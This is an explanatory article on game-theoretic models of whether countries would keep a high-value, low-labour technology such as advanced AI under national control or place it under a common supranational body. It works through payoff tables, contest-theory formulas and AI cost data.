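# National or supranational control of a high-value technology: game-theoretic models of when countries cooperate

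## What choice do these models describe?

Some technologies give whoever holds them a great deal of value for very little labour or capital. Economists and political scientists have modelled how countries would deal with such a technology using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each country might keep its own control of the technology, and fight for it if necessary, or the countries might place it under a common body. Most recent authors have advanced artificial intelligence in mind, while their predecessors in the 1940s were thinking about atomic energy.

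The simplest version has two identical countries, A and B, and a technology worth 100 to whoever controls it. This total value is usually called the prize, written V. The unit is arbitrary, and setting V to 100 lets shares read as percentages. Each country chooses either national or supranational control. Under *national control*, each country holds and uses the technology, or fights for it, on its own authority. Under *supranational control*, a body above the member states holds the technology and divides its proceeds by an agreed rule. For two identical members, the obvious rule is half each.

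An old plan for atomic energy shows what supranational control would involve in practice. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, commonly called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) advised the US State Department to seek an Atomic Development Authority. This agency would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the plants that produce bomb material, and do all research on explosives. Countries would keep the harmless activities, under licence. The agency's charter would have to divide nations' contributions and benefits fairly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) similarly proposes a treaty-based consortium that would develop advanced AI and distribute the gains among its member states.

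### Arrangements that resemble supranational control

Under a treaty to refrain, countries agree not to build the technology, or not to build it beyond some limit. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which two leading AI powers stop advancing capability, continue safety research, and keep their strategic positions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a ceiling on the computing power used to train an AI system, which the signatories would raise in steps. No common body owns the technology in either case. While a treaty to refrain lasts, nobody collects whatever part of the 100 depends on further development, so countries have little reason to sign unless the technology is dangerous or the race to build it uses up a lot of resources. Supranational control can be worth joining even for a harmless technology, because the members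 still collect the prize and avoid spending resources fighting over it.

Barnard and colleagues thought the difference also mattered for policing. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to work out what each mine is for. They don't have to do this if only the agency may mine, because any national mine is then a violation.

In a joint research project, the members share the costs and each gets the results. One example is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor. According to ITER, Europe bears 45.6 percent of the construction costs and six other members bear 9.1 percent each, yet every member gets all of the scientific results and intellectual property. This works because sharing knowledge doesn't use it up, and because each member can then design its own prototype power reactor, so the joint phase ends in national control. *Computing Power and the Governance of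 Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the popular phrase "CERN for AI" to CERN, the International Space Station and ITER, but the phrase alone doesn't make clear whether its user wants a shared laboratory or a shared owner.

An owner can also promise to share. Suppose A controls the technology and pledges half the proceeds to B. While A keeps its word, B's income is the same as under supranational control. But A can stop paying, and B has no vote or key to prevent it.

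Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) combines joint control and a promise in one plan. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) The founding members would all have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, and nobody could decrypt the finished AI model without two thirds of them. Countries outside the project that agree to stop training the most advanced models would get cheap access, trade and part of a 10 percent reserve of equity, but little say in how the project runs, so for them the plan is close to a promise. Even for members, it is a borderline case of joint control, because a simple majority settles most questions and the United States alone would hold 52 percent of the votes.

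### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A *player* is whoever makes a choice, here a country. A *strategy* is an option open to that player, and a *payoff* is what the player gets once everyone has chosen. The table below gives country A's payoff first and country B's second. The numbers are illustrative and based on standard contest theory; they do not come from any paper.

| | B keeps to supranational control | B goes for national control |
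|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to supranational control** | 50, 50 | 0, 90 |
| **A goes for national control** | 90, 0 | 25, 25 |

If both countries keep to the common body, they split the 100, assuming for now that the body wastes nothing. If both go for national control, they enter a *contest*, a game in which each country spends resources to raise its chance, or its share, of the prize. Each spends 25, the amount two equal rivals would choose in the textbook version, and wins half the time, so the average payoff is 50 minus 25, or 25. In the two remaining cells, one country attempts a *seizure*, taking the technology for itself while the other keeps to the agreement. Because the other is unprepared, the seizer spends only 10, which leaves it with 90 and its partner with nothing.

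If B keeps to the agreement, A gets 90 by seizing control and 50 by staying loyal. If B goes for national control, A gets 25 by fighting and 0 by staying loyal. National control is therefore A's *dominant strategy*, meaning that it gives A a better result whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both choose national control and get 25 each instead of 50, because the fight uses up half of the 100 they could have shared.

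That outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no country gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and there can be more than one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care most about being together. Meeting at either shop is stable, and the theory alone doesn't predict which one they will pick.

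### The four games

Game theorists have standard letters for the four payoffs in such a table:

- **T**, the temptation, goes to a country that defects while the other cooperates (90 above).
- **R**, the reward, goes to each when both cooperate (50).
- **P**, the punishment, goes to each when both defect (25).
- **S**, the sucker's payoff, goes to a country that cooperates while the other defects (0).

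Cooperating here means keeping to supranational control, and defecting means going for national control.

Two differences between these payoffs largely determine whether a country cooperates. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) calls them *greed* and *fear*. Greed is T − R, what a country gains by defecting when its partner cooperates, and fear is P − S, what it saves by defecting when its partner defects. Each can be positive or negative, so there are four possible games.

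| Game | Ordering | Example (T, R, P, S) | Greed | Fear | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 90, 50, 25, 0 | 40 | 25 | Both defect |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | R > T > P > S | 40, 50, 25, 0 | −10 | 25 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 90, 50, −10, 0 | 40 | −10 | One defects and the other gives way |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | 40, 50, −10, 0 | −10 | −10 | Both cooperate |

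The first row is the *prisoner's dilemma*, the game already described. Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, points out that it is the only two-player game in which both sides' dominant strategies lead to an outcome worse for both than another they could have reached.

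Suppose next that a country which seizes the technology from a cooperating partner suffers a penalty of 50. T falls from 90 to 40, below R, and the game becomes an *assurance game*, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. If A believes that B will cooperate with probability q, A expects 50q from cooperating and 40q + 25(1 − q) from defecting. The two are equal at q = 5/7, so A needs to be more than about 71 percent confident that B will cooperate. Two countries that would both like supranational control can therefore fail to achieve it just because they don't trust each other enough.

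The game becomes *Chicken* if the penalty is removed and open conflict becomes ruinous. If a fight costs each side 60 instead of 25, in destruction as well as spending, P is −10, and a country facing a determined rival would rather get nothing than fight. Each country therefore wants to commit to defecting first, like the driver in Clifton's account who visibly throws out the steering wheel. Besides the two stable outcomes in the table, there is an equilibrium in which each country chooses at random. With these numbers, each defects 80 percent of the time, and they fight 64 percent of the time.

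In *harmony* the penalty and the ruinous fight are both present. Cooperation is the dominant strategy and there is no dilemma to solve.

In all four rows, R is greater than P, meaning that both countries do better under the common body than in an open contest. This assumption needs a separate argument, because a common body may waste part of the prize.

Authors who disagree about whether countries could cooperate over AI often disagree about which row applies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's payoff is its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability, so a country that slows down alone always does worse. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the game depends on how bad it would be to lose control of the technology. If it would be bad enough, pausing is each state's best choice whatever the other does. If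 it would be less bad, the game can become one of trust, and if less bad still, a race. Both works treat cooperation as restraint rather than joint ownership, but the payoff orderings work the same way.

### Why the countries are identical

Real countries differ enormously in strength, but modellers often start with identical ones to separate two explanations for a failure to cooperate. A strong country might refuse to join a common body because the payoffs reward defection, or because it expects to win. If the countries are identical, any failure to cooperate has to come from the payoffs. The algebra is also easier, since the same reasoning applies to both countries.

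Identical countries can end up with different results. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) draws each team's capability at random from the same range. Before the draw, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning, but only one wins.

Assuming that the two states are evenly matched affects the results. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the pull towards a race is strongest when the states are level. Gan finds something similar for pauses. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader, and deterring it from cheating then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So the symmetric case may be an unusually hard one for cooperation between rivals. It also leaves out a possibility that arises only when there is a gap, that the leader prefers to pause while the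 follower races to overtake it. That omission matters for AI, where Finke assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

Work on environmental treaties suggests that assuming identical countries can either overstate or understate cooperation. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) starts with a coalition of three identical countries and shows that if one of them is made smaller, no coalition of more than two is stable. But *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) cites research by Scott Barrett and Matthew McGinty in which differences in countries' costs and benefits can enlarge a coalition and its gains.

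These models also leave out bargaining. An equal split is the obvious choice between equal countries, but not when one country could expect to win 80 percent of contests.

### Where the models come from

The oldest source is the debate on atomic energy in 1946, the year of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control. Barnard and colleagues already had the central idea that rivalry between nations makes inspection unworkable and that an international owner removes the rivalry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with the dilemma's payoffs a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prison sentences. Contest theory came from economists such as Gordon Tullock, who studied lobbying, and others applied it to war. Gan cites Michelle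 Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas for the result that conflict can be an equilibrium even when nobody misjudges anything, because an advantage won today carries over into the future. Environmental economists modelled treaties that must enforce themselves because there is no world government. The formal AI race models began with Armstrong and colleagues, who modelled teams skimping on safety to finish first and already suggested merging them. Many more such models appeared in 2025 and 2026. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race even though they expect to lose by it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the American and Chinese race as a series of games, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when two rival firms would slow down without a government making them.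 Most of this recent work models a choice between racing and holding back. Joint ownership, which Barnard and colleagues put first, seldom appears as a strategy, so applying the results to supranational control requires first working out the payoffs to members of a common body.

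## What follows if the technology needs little labour or capital?

In the games so far, whoever holds the technology receives 100 and pays nothing to run it. This is a strong assumption, because production normally takes capital and labour, which have to be paid for. Economists often model output as Y = A·Kᵃ·Lᵇ, where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the state of technology. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to capital and labour. If each input earns what it adds to output, capital gets a fraction a of the total, labour gets a fraction b, and the owner of the technology keeps the remaining 1 − a − b.

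In a factory with a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, the owner keeps 10 percent of output. With a = b = 0.01, the owner keeps 98 percent, and doubling both the machines and the workforce would raise output by only about 1.4 percent. Economists call this income *rent*, a payment beyond what it takes to keep the inputs in use. The low-input assumption is that a and b are close to zero for a country that has the technology, and that a country without it produces nothing. Output then depends almost entirely on whether a country has the technology, and nearly all of that output is rent.

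### Sharing the cost

Countries usually build expensive things together to share the cost, as the members of ITER do. Suppose a project costs F, is worth v to each of n countries, and produces results that all of them can use. A country that builds it alone gets v − F. If all n countries share the cost equally, each gets v − F/n, so pooling saves each of them F(n − 1)/n. The table applies these formulas to two countries with v = 40. The numbers are only illustrative.

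| Cost F | Each country alone | Each country in a joint project | Saving from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −20 | 10 | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

If the technology's cost, F, is 60, neither country would build it alone, so they can get it only by pooling. If F is 30, either could build it alone, but both prefer to share the cost. If F is zero, there is no cost to share. In practice, pooling stops being worthwhile before F reaches zero, because joint projects have costs of their own. If negotiating and dividing up contracts costs each member 5, two countries gain from pooling only when F is above 10.

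Countries undertake joint projects to win export sales as well as to share costs. The United States developed the Joint Strike Fighter, its most advanced fighter aircraft, with foreign partners, and *Capturing Fortress Europe* argues that the main reason was to win sales in Western Europe at a time when weapons budgets were falling sharply. In return, the partners received a share of the work and some of the technology. A technology that needs little labour or capital makes that kind of deal harder, because there is hardly any work to share. A country that wanted its partners' consent would have to offer money, access or votes instead.

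### Partners who are also rivals

Tucker (1991), in *Partners and rivals*, modelled joint work on advanced technology between two players, such as firms, that could become competitors. The stronger player gains from the work itself but dislikes losing ground to the weaker one. Its net payoff in *Partners and rivals* is

y = κx − αeˣ

where x is the weaker player's capability divided by the stronger player's. If the weaker scores 2 on a five-point scale and the stronger scores 4, x is 0.5. The first term is the benefit of collaborating, which grows with the partner's ability. The second is the loss of relative position, and α measures how much the stronger player minds it.

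A very weak partner contributes little, while a nearly equal one may soon catch up, so the stronger player's payoff peaks in between, at x = ln(κ/α). With κ = 2 and α = 1, chosen for illustration, the best partner is about 69 percent as capable as the stronger player. If α rises to 1.5, the figure drops to 29 percent. Whenever the peak falls short of equality, the payoff is negative even at the peak, about −0.6 in the first example, so the stronger player won't join unless somebody pays it to. This fits what Tucker calls the compensation principle, that the weaker player has to accept worse terms or make a side-payment. The article's evidence is a comparison of two Franco-German military aircraft projects, one between partners with a moderate gap in ability and one between near-equals, which can illustrate the model but, with only two cases, can't do much to confirm it.

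A partner in an ordinary project brings money or skill. When European firms developed an engine for a new fighter, the German partner was strong in compressors, the British in the thrust-generating section and the Italian in gearboxes. If the technology needs neither money nor engineers, κ falls towards zero and only −αeˣ is left in the formula, which is negative for every possible partner and most negative for an equal one. Tucker also cites the political scientist Joseph Grieco, who argues that a state is more sensitive to relative losses when the partner is a long-term adversary, when the matter concerns security, and when a country can easily turn its gains into new capabilities. All three conditions plausibly apply to the United States and China over AI.

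The usual kind of model predicts that strong countries would keep a technology to themselves if it needs little labour or capital. That model assumes that countries that don't collaborate can work alone in peace, whereas in the contest games they fight, which uses up half the prize. A partner's only valuable contribution to a common body is then its agreement not to fight. Whether that is enough to justify sharing the technology depends on how much of the prize a fight would use up.

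### Seizure, entry and secrecy

Someone who conquers an ordinary economy needs its people to keep working. Before the First World War, Norman Angell argued that conquest is unprofitable because a modern country's wealth depends on commerce and credit that an invader would disrupt. The political scientist Peter Liberman later argued, from cases such as the German occupation of Western Europe, that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal from an industrial society. They disagreed about how much the conquered can withhold, which hardly matters if the technology needs few workers. If 80 of an economy's 100 units of output need willing workers, and resistance halves that part, the conqueror collects 60, before the cost of the occupation. If only 2 of the 100 need willing workers, the conqueror collects 99.

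A technology that needs little labour or capital is more like oil than industry. An oil field produces a large rent with a small workforce, and a government funded by that rent depends less on taxing its people. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state. Unlike an oil field, which cannot be moved, an AI model is a set of files that a thief can copy and an owner can delete.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) discusses the same problem inside a single country. It sets out the argument that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed workers, who could strike. Once robots do all the work, workers lose that leverage, and people who want a secure income need some control over the machines. The most extreme remedy it considers is to give citizens devices that can shut down or destroy some of the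 equipment. Countries could use such devices against each other. If B can disable the data centres that A is about to seize, A has much less to gain, although B must be willing to destroy something valuable.

But the loss of leverage may matter less than this argument suggests. Developed countries already make large transfers to elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. Trammell and Ho explain this as an equilibrium in which taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes anyone who stops paying. Members of a common body could likewise keep paying a country that contributes nothing, as long as they would punish any member that stopped. But they warn that a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could upset an arrangement that rests only on the expectation of punishment. Countries have more reason to worry about this than citizens do, since no court stands above them.

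Low costs also let more countries in. Suppose every entrant pays F and they all split the 100 equally. If F is 30, three countries can enter at a profit, but a fourth would lose money. If F is 5, up to twenty can at least break even. Production may also become easier to move. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz, 2026) raises the possibility that, if production depends much less on human labour, a country that taxes or regulates AI could drive it to places with looser rules. Governments might respond by setting targets for domestic production, which would be a move towards national control.

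A technology that needs little labour or capital is tempting to seize. It also makes cheating on an agreement harder to detect, because a programme with a small staff and little equipment leaves few traces for inspectors to find.

### When is there something to fight over?

None of this leads to conflict unless one country's use of the technology makes another worse off. Suppose a country gets 100 from the technology if it is the only user, and 100 − d if the other country uses it too. Shutting the other out is therefore worth d to it.

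If d, the value each country loses when the other also uses the technology, is zero, each can run its own copy and get the full 100. The recipe for a medicine is roughly like this, at least for countries that only want to treat their own patients. Neither side gains by taking the other's copy, so national control is peaceful and a common body would only add administrative work. If d is 50, two users get 50 each, and the total is 100, as in the basic game with its fixed prize. If d is 80, each gets only 20, and their combined 40 is less than the 100 either would get alone. Military uses can work this way, because much of a weapon's value depends on the other side not having it.

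Peaceful trade can also produce rivalry. Gomory and William Baumol used the classical Ricardo model, in which countries specialise in what they make relatively cheaply, to study what happens to industrialised countries when others catch up. A country that improves its industries can add to total world output, but it also competes with existing producers, and its gains often leave its trading partner worse off. This result concerns ordinary industries, which employ many people, but it shows that d can be above zero even if nobody uses the technology as a weapon.

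Copying is a further problem for the low-input assumption. A technology that is cheap to run and easy to copy may be very useful and still earn almost no rent, because competing suppliers drive the price down to the cost of running it, and the benefit goes to users. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes this argument about AI. In its account, as machines take over any work that people can measure, the price of that work falls towards the cost of the computing, and the rents move to what stays scarce, namely reliable ways to check the machines' output, proof of where it came from, and someone willing to insure the results.

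So a technology that needs little labour or capital yields a prize of 100 only if something also keeps other countries out, such as secrecy, control of the necessary chips or the threat of force, or if its value lies in being ahead. V is therefore better thought of as the value of exclusive or leading control than as the technology's total usefulness.

### Does AI fit the assumption?

In late 2026, AI fits the assumption of little labour quite well. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million as of May 2026, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies.

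Frontier AI currently needs a lot of capital. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's November securities filing that it had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A slightly later version of the filing put the total at $900.9 billion, with about half due before the end of 2030 and $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's actual spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

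The company's accounts also give a rough test of whether its income is rent. Under the low-input assumption, almost all revenue would be left over after expenses. Nolan reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter and operating expenses of $17.5 billion. Excluding stock-based pay and charges for a donation programme, the operating margin was 15 percent. Although these figures probably understate what the existing models could earn, since a growing company also spends on unfinished models, the margin is still far below 98 percent.

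The cost of training AI at the frontier is also growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI (2026). At that rate, F would be about twelve times as high after two years. This strengthens the cost-sharing case for building frontier AI jointly, at least for countries that couldn't afford to build it alone.

Meanwhile, any given level of AI ability is getting much cheaper to use. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost around 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop.

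The estimates all show costs falling, but the exact rate is uncertain. Roodman and Bye found slower declines for games (7- to 10-fold a year) than for mathematics (16- to 19-fold), and caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

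These trends are compatible because one is in the cost of building the best model and the other is in the cost of using a model as good as last year's. A country can often get the older ability without paying for the training, because anyone can download an open model. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Running these models is the closest AI comes to needing little labour or capital, but so many people can have them that there is little rent to collect and not much reason to fight over them.

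The finished model, while it is still ahead of its rivals, is probably the best fit for the contest games. Building it takes a great deal of capital, but someone who seizes it doesn't pay for that. The same is true of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. A country that captured one intact would pay only the operating cost.

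The technology might not stay valuable for long after it was seized. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls fastest at the start, by 66 percent a quarter. Whoever seized a model but couldn't build the next one would soon hold something that others could get cheaply. The gain would be large and lasting only if a temporary lead became permanent, for instance because the leading model helped its owner build better models or disarm its rivals.

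Full automation would remove the need for labour but not for capital. In the future that Trammell and Ho discuss, a much larger share of income may go to the owners of machines, making capital more important than it is now. This has a limited effect on the games in which countries fight over the technology, because the need for capital gives them a reason to pool only until the project is paid for. Suppose A and B each pay 30 towards a project that costs 60 and yields 100, and each expects 50 back. Once the technology works, both have already spent their 30, so A faces the same choice as in the basic game, between 50 from staying loyal and 90 from seizing everything.

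## When are identical countries better off under supranational control?

Two identical countries do better under a common body if running it wastes less of the prize than fighting over the technology would. In the basic game this was true by assumption, because the common body used up none of the prize of 100 and fighting used up half. In practice, a common body uses up some of the prize, and some rivalries use up little. To compare the two, we assume for now that countries that join a common body stay loyal to it.

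### The nearest published models

Nobody seems to have published a standard model in which countries choose between keeping a technology that needs little labour or capital and handing it to a common body. The parts of such a model are scattered across work on AI races, deals between rivals, the founding of governments and armed contests.

In the AI race models of Gan and of Roussel and colleagues, players choose between racing and pausing, and there is no common owner. In a model from RAND, an American research institute, players choose whether to accelerate. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed, from no development to full speed. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but development is free. Rivalry therefore wastes no money in this model, and the only reason to slow down is to avoid a disaster.

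Models of deals between rivals come closer to supranational control. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), any two participants in a race may agree to cooperate. Cooperation raises the value of both their projects, and they split the increase equally. If the projects are worth 60 and 40 (illustrative numbers) and cooperation adds 20 to the total, they end up worth 70 and 50. But the partners still own their projects separately and check on each other without a third party.

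The same model has a formula that helps explain why equal sharing would calm a race. The leader gets a share 1 − S of the technology's value and the follower gets S. Leading pays better than following only if the value is above

V\* = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

where I is what the leader has to invest and π is in effect the probability that the technology works safely, which rises with the time spent on safety research. With I = 10 and π = 0.5, again for illustration, the threshold is 25 if the follower gets 10 percent of the value and 100 if it gets 40 percent. If the split is even, no value is high enough to make leading worth the investment. An equal division is what a common body would offer two identical members, so it should remove this particular reason to rush.

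Other deals don't change who owns the technology. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study a Windfall Clause, under which AI developers commit in advance to donating a significant portion of any extremely large profits to good causes. They find that firms can benefit from joining, but the players are companies, not countries, and the money goes to good causes instead of to a rival. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology, while the leader keeps it and shares knowledge from other fields in return. This can work where a promise of money would fail, because the laggard can go back to racing if the leader stops sharing.

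Political scientists and economists have also modelled the founding of a common authority. Relations between states are usually called anarchic, which means only that no ultimate authority regulates them (Skaperdas 2005, *Anarchy*). In *Choosing anarchy*, Kim and Wolford (2014) treat anarchy as something countries choose. Countries can enforce their agreements themselves, which is inefficient, or pay an upfront cost to delegate punishment to a third party. That is close to the choice between national and supranational control, except that the third party punishes violations and doesn't own anything.

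*Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) models a similar choice, but its players are two elite blocs inside one would-be state rather than two countries. Each bloc chooses unification or fragmentation, and a unified government forms only if both choose unification. Fragmentation lets each bloc keep local control and extract money informally. If two countries used the same rule for a treaty, neither would risk being the only one to give up its technology, since one refusal would leave both with national control. But they could easily fail to reach a treaty that would benefit both. If country A expects country B to refuse, A's signature changes nothing, so A has no particular reason to sign.

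### How much of the prize does a contest use up?

These models leave out the cost of fighting over the technology, which contest theory includes. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) describes the standard version, called a Tullock contest. Two countries choose their military spending at the same time, and each country's chance of winning is its share of the total. If A spends 30 and B spends 10, A has a three in four chance of winning. The formulas below use textbook methods to extend the contest to n countries, and the numbers are illustrative.

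Suppose that country i spends xᵢ and the others together spend X. Its average payoff is its share of the prize minus its spending:

payoff = V·xᵢ/(xᵢ + X) − xᵢ

One more unit of spending costs 1 and raises the country's winnings by about V·X/(xᵢ + X)². It pays to keep spending until these are equal. Identical countries all spend the same amount x, so X is (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes

V(n − 1)x/(nx)² = 1, which gives x = (n − 1)V/n²

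Each country wins V/n on average, so after paying for its arms it nets V/n − (n − 1)V/n², which simplifies to V/n².

For two countries and a prize of 100, x is 25. At that level, neither country gains by spending more or less while the other stays at 25. If both spent only 10, A could spend one more unit and raise its chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 percent, which adds 2.4 to its expected winnings at a cost of 1. Once both spend 25, an extra unit adds only 0.98. If A drops to 10 while B stays at 25, A wins 29 percent of the time and nets about 19 on average instead of 25.

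Under supranational control each country gets (1 − g)V/n, where g is the *governance loss*, the fraction of the prize lost because a common body runs the technology. This is more than V/n² whenever

g < (n − 1)/n

The right-hand side is the break-even loss, the most that a common body can waste before its members would have done better fighting.

| Countries | Each spends in a contest | All spend together | Each nets under national control | Each gets from a costless common body | Break-even loss |
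|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 67% |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 20 | 80% |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 | 90% |

Identical countries get equal shares under either arrangement, so they are better off under whichever leaves more to divide. The loss and the spending both reduce that amount, so the break-even loss equals the total spending.

With five countries, a common body could waste three quarters of the prize and still leave them better off than the contest would. This result depends heavily on the formula. A five-member body would probably also be slower and more expensive than a two-member one, and the comparison changes if only some of the countries join.

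### Weak rivalry

In the Tullock contest, a country that spends twice as much as its only rival is twice as likely as that rival to win. Other contests are more or less sensitive to spending. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) calls a race "decisive" when a small lead in performance brings a larger chance of victory. Contest theorists capture something similar with an exponent r. If country i spends xᵢ, its chance of winning is xᵢʳ divided by the sum of every country's xʳ. When A spends twice as much as B, its only rival, A wins 53 percent of the time if r is 0.2, 67 percent if r is 1 and 80 percent if r is 2.

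The same derivation as before now gives spending of x = r(n − 1)V/n², and a common body is better if

g < r(n − 1)/n

| Decisiveness r | Each of two countries spends | Each nets under national control | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

When r is low, extra spending hardly changes a country's chance of winning, so under national control the two countries spend only a small part of the prize's value competing for it. A common body has little waste to eliminate, and even a fairly efficient one can make its members worse off. At r = 2, the two countries together spend as much as the prize is worth. The formula doesn't hold above r = 2, because each country would rather drop out than match its rival's spending.

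Rivalry can also be weak because most of the prize isn't in dispute. Caro-Burnett and colleagues say that the contest model best fits resources that are valuable and insecurely held, such as the Falkland Islands or the oil-rich border between Iran and Iraq. By contrast, a country's gains from using AI in its own hospitals are secure. Suppose the technology is worth 100 in total, each of two countries can safely count on 40 from its own use, and only the remaining 20 depends on who is ahead. With r = 1, each spends 5 on the contest, a quarter of the disputed 20, and nets 45. A common body would save the 10 that the countries spend on the contest but put the whole 100 under joint management, so they are better off with it only if joint management loses less than 10 percent. Roussel and colleagues use a comparable variable, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where coming first brings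 no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

It's hard to say how decisive a contest over AI would be. If other countries can copy last year's best model cheaply, heavy spending buys a lead of a few months and r is probably low. But if such a lead is enough to disable a rival's military or its data centres, r could be very high. People who disagree about r will disagree about supranational control even if they agree about everything else in the model.

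### Why peaceful countries still pay to arm

Under national control, countries can spend as much on arms as the contest formula gives, even if they never fight. Caro-Burnett and colleagues add a stage in which the two countries see each other's arms and can then settle, dividing the prize in proportion to their military power and avoiding the destruction of war. Each still arms, because a stronger country gets a larger share of the settlement. With a prize of 100 and r = 1, each again spends 25, receives 50 and nets 25. In a single round of this model, the countries can avoid arming altogether only if war would destroy the vast majority of the prize.

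If the countries can't settle, national control is even worse. Suppose fighting destroys 40 percent of the prize, leaving 60 of the original 100. Each country then spends 15 competing for it and nets 15, so both would be better off under a common body as long as it lost less than 70 percent of the original prize.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models the same problem over a longer period. Two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help a state deter or carry out an attack, and also get its way in other disputes. The states can cooperate by limiting how much they arm, but only up to a point, because a state that disarmed too far would tempt the other to attack. Part of the cost of anarchy is therefore what states spend on weapons that deter attacks but are never used.

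A common body saves only what the countries would have spent on arms without it, so the break-even governance loss is lower when they can limit their arms on their own. If two countries hold their arms at 10 each, national control gives each of them 40, and the break-even loss falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. If they get down to 2 each, it falls to 4 percent. Countries that can trust each other to disarm completely don't need a common body to save on arms.

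Caro-Burnett and colleagues note that in the simplest repeated version of the contest, patient states can sustain peace without arms. They doubt that this describes the world, given how many arms races there have been, and their own model adds the possibility that a victor can eliminate its rival. If elimination is permanent, patience makes things worse because a patient country cares more about holding the resource forever. In the limit, as countries become more patient, open conflict with extremely high arming becomes unavoidable. A technology that gave its first owner permanent control would be this kind of prize, so the saving from a common body would be very large.

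### Insurance

The formulas so far use only average winnings, so a certain 50 is worth the same as an even chance of 100 or nothing. Most people would prefer the certain 50, and a government responsible for its country's security might too. That preference gives countries a second reason to share, even if none of them spends anything on arms.

Economists represent a dislike of gambling with a utility function that flattens as income rises. A common choice is the square root, under which 100 is worth 10 units of utility and 25 is worth 5. Suppose two countries have equal chances of winning a prize of 100, and the loser gets nothing. Each has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as from a guaranteed 25. A supranational body that wastes a fraction g of the prize and splits the rest equally gives each country 50(1 − g), so both would join even if it wasted almost half of the prize.

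The 50 percent figure comes from the choice of a square-root utility function, and it equals the break-even loss in the contest only by coincidence. A less risk-averse country, whose utility is income to the power 0.8, would accept a loss of only about 16 percent.

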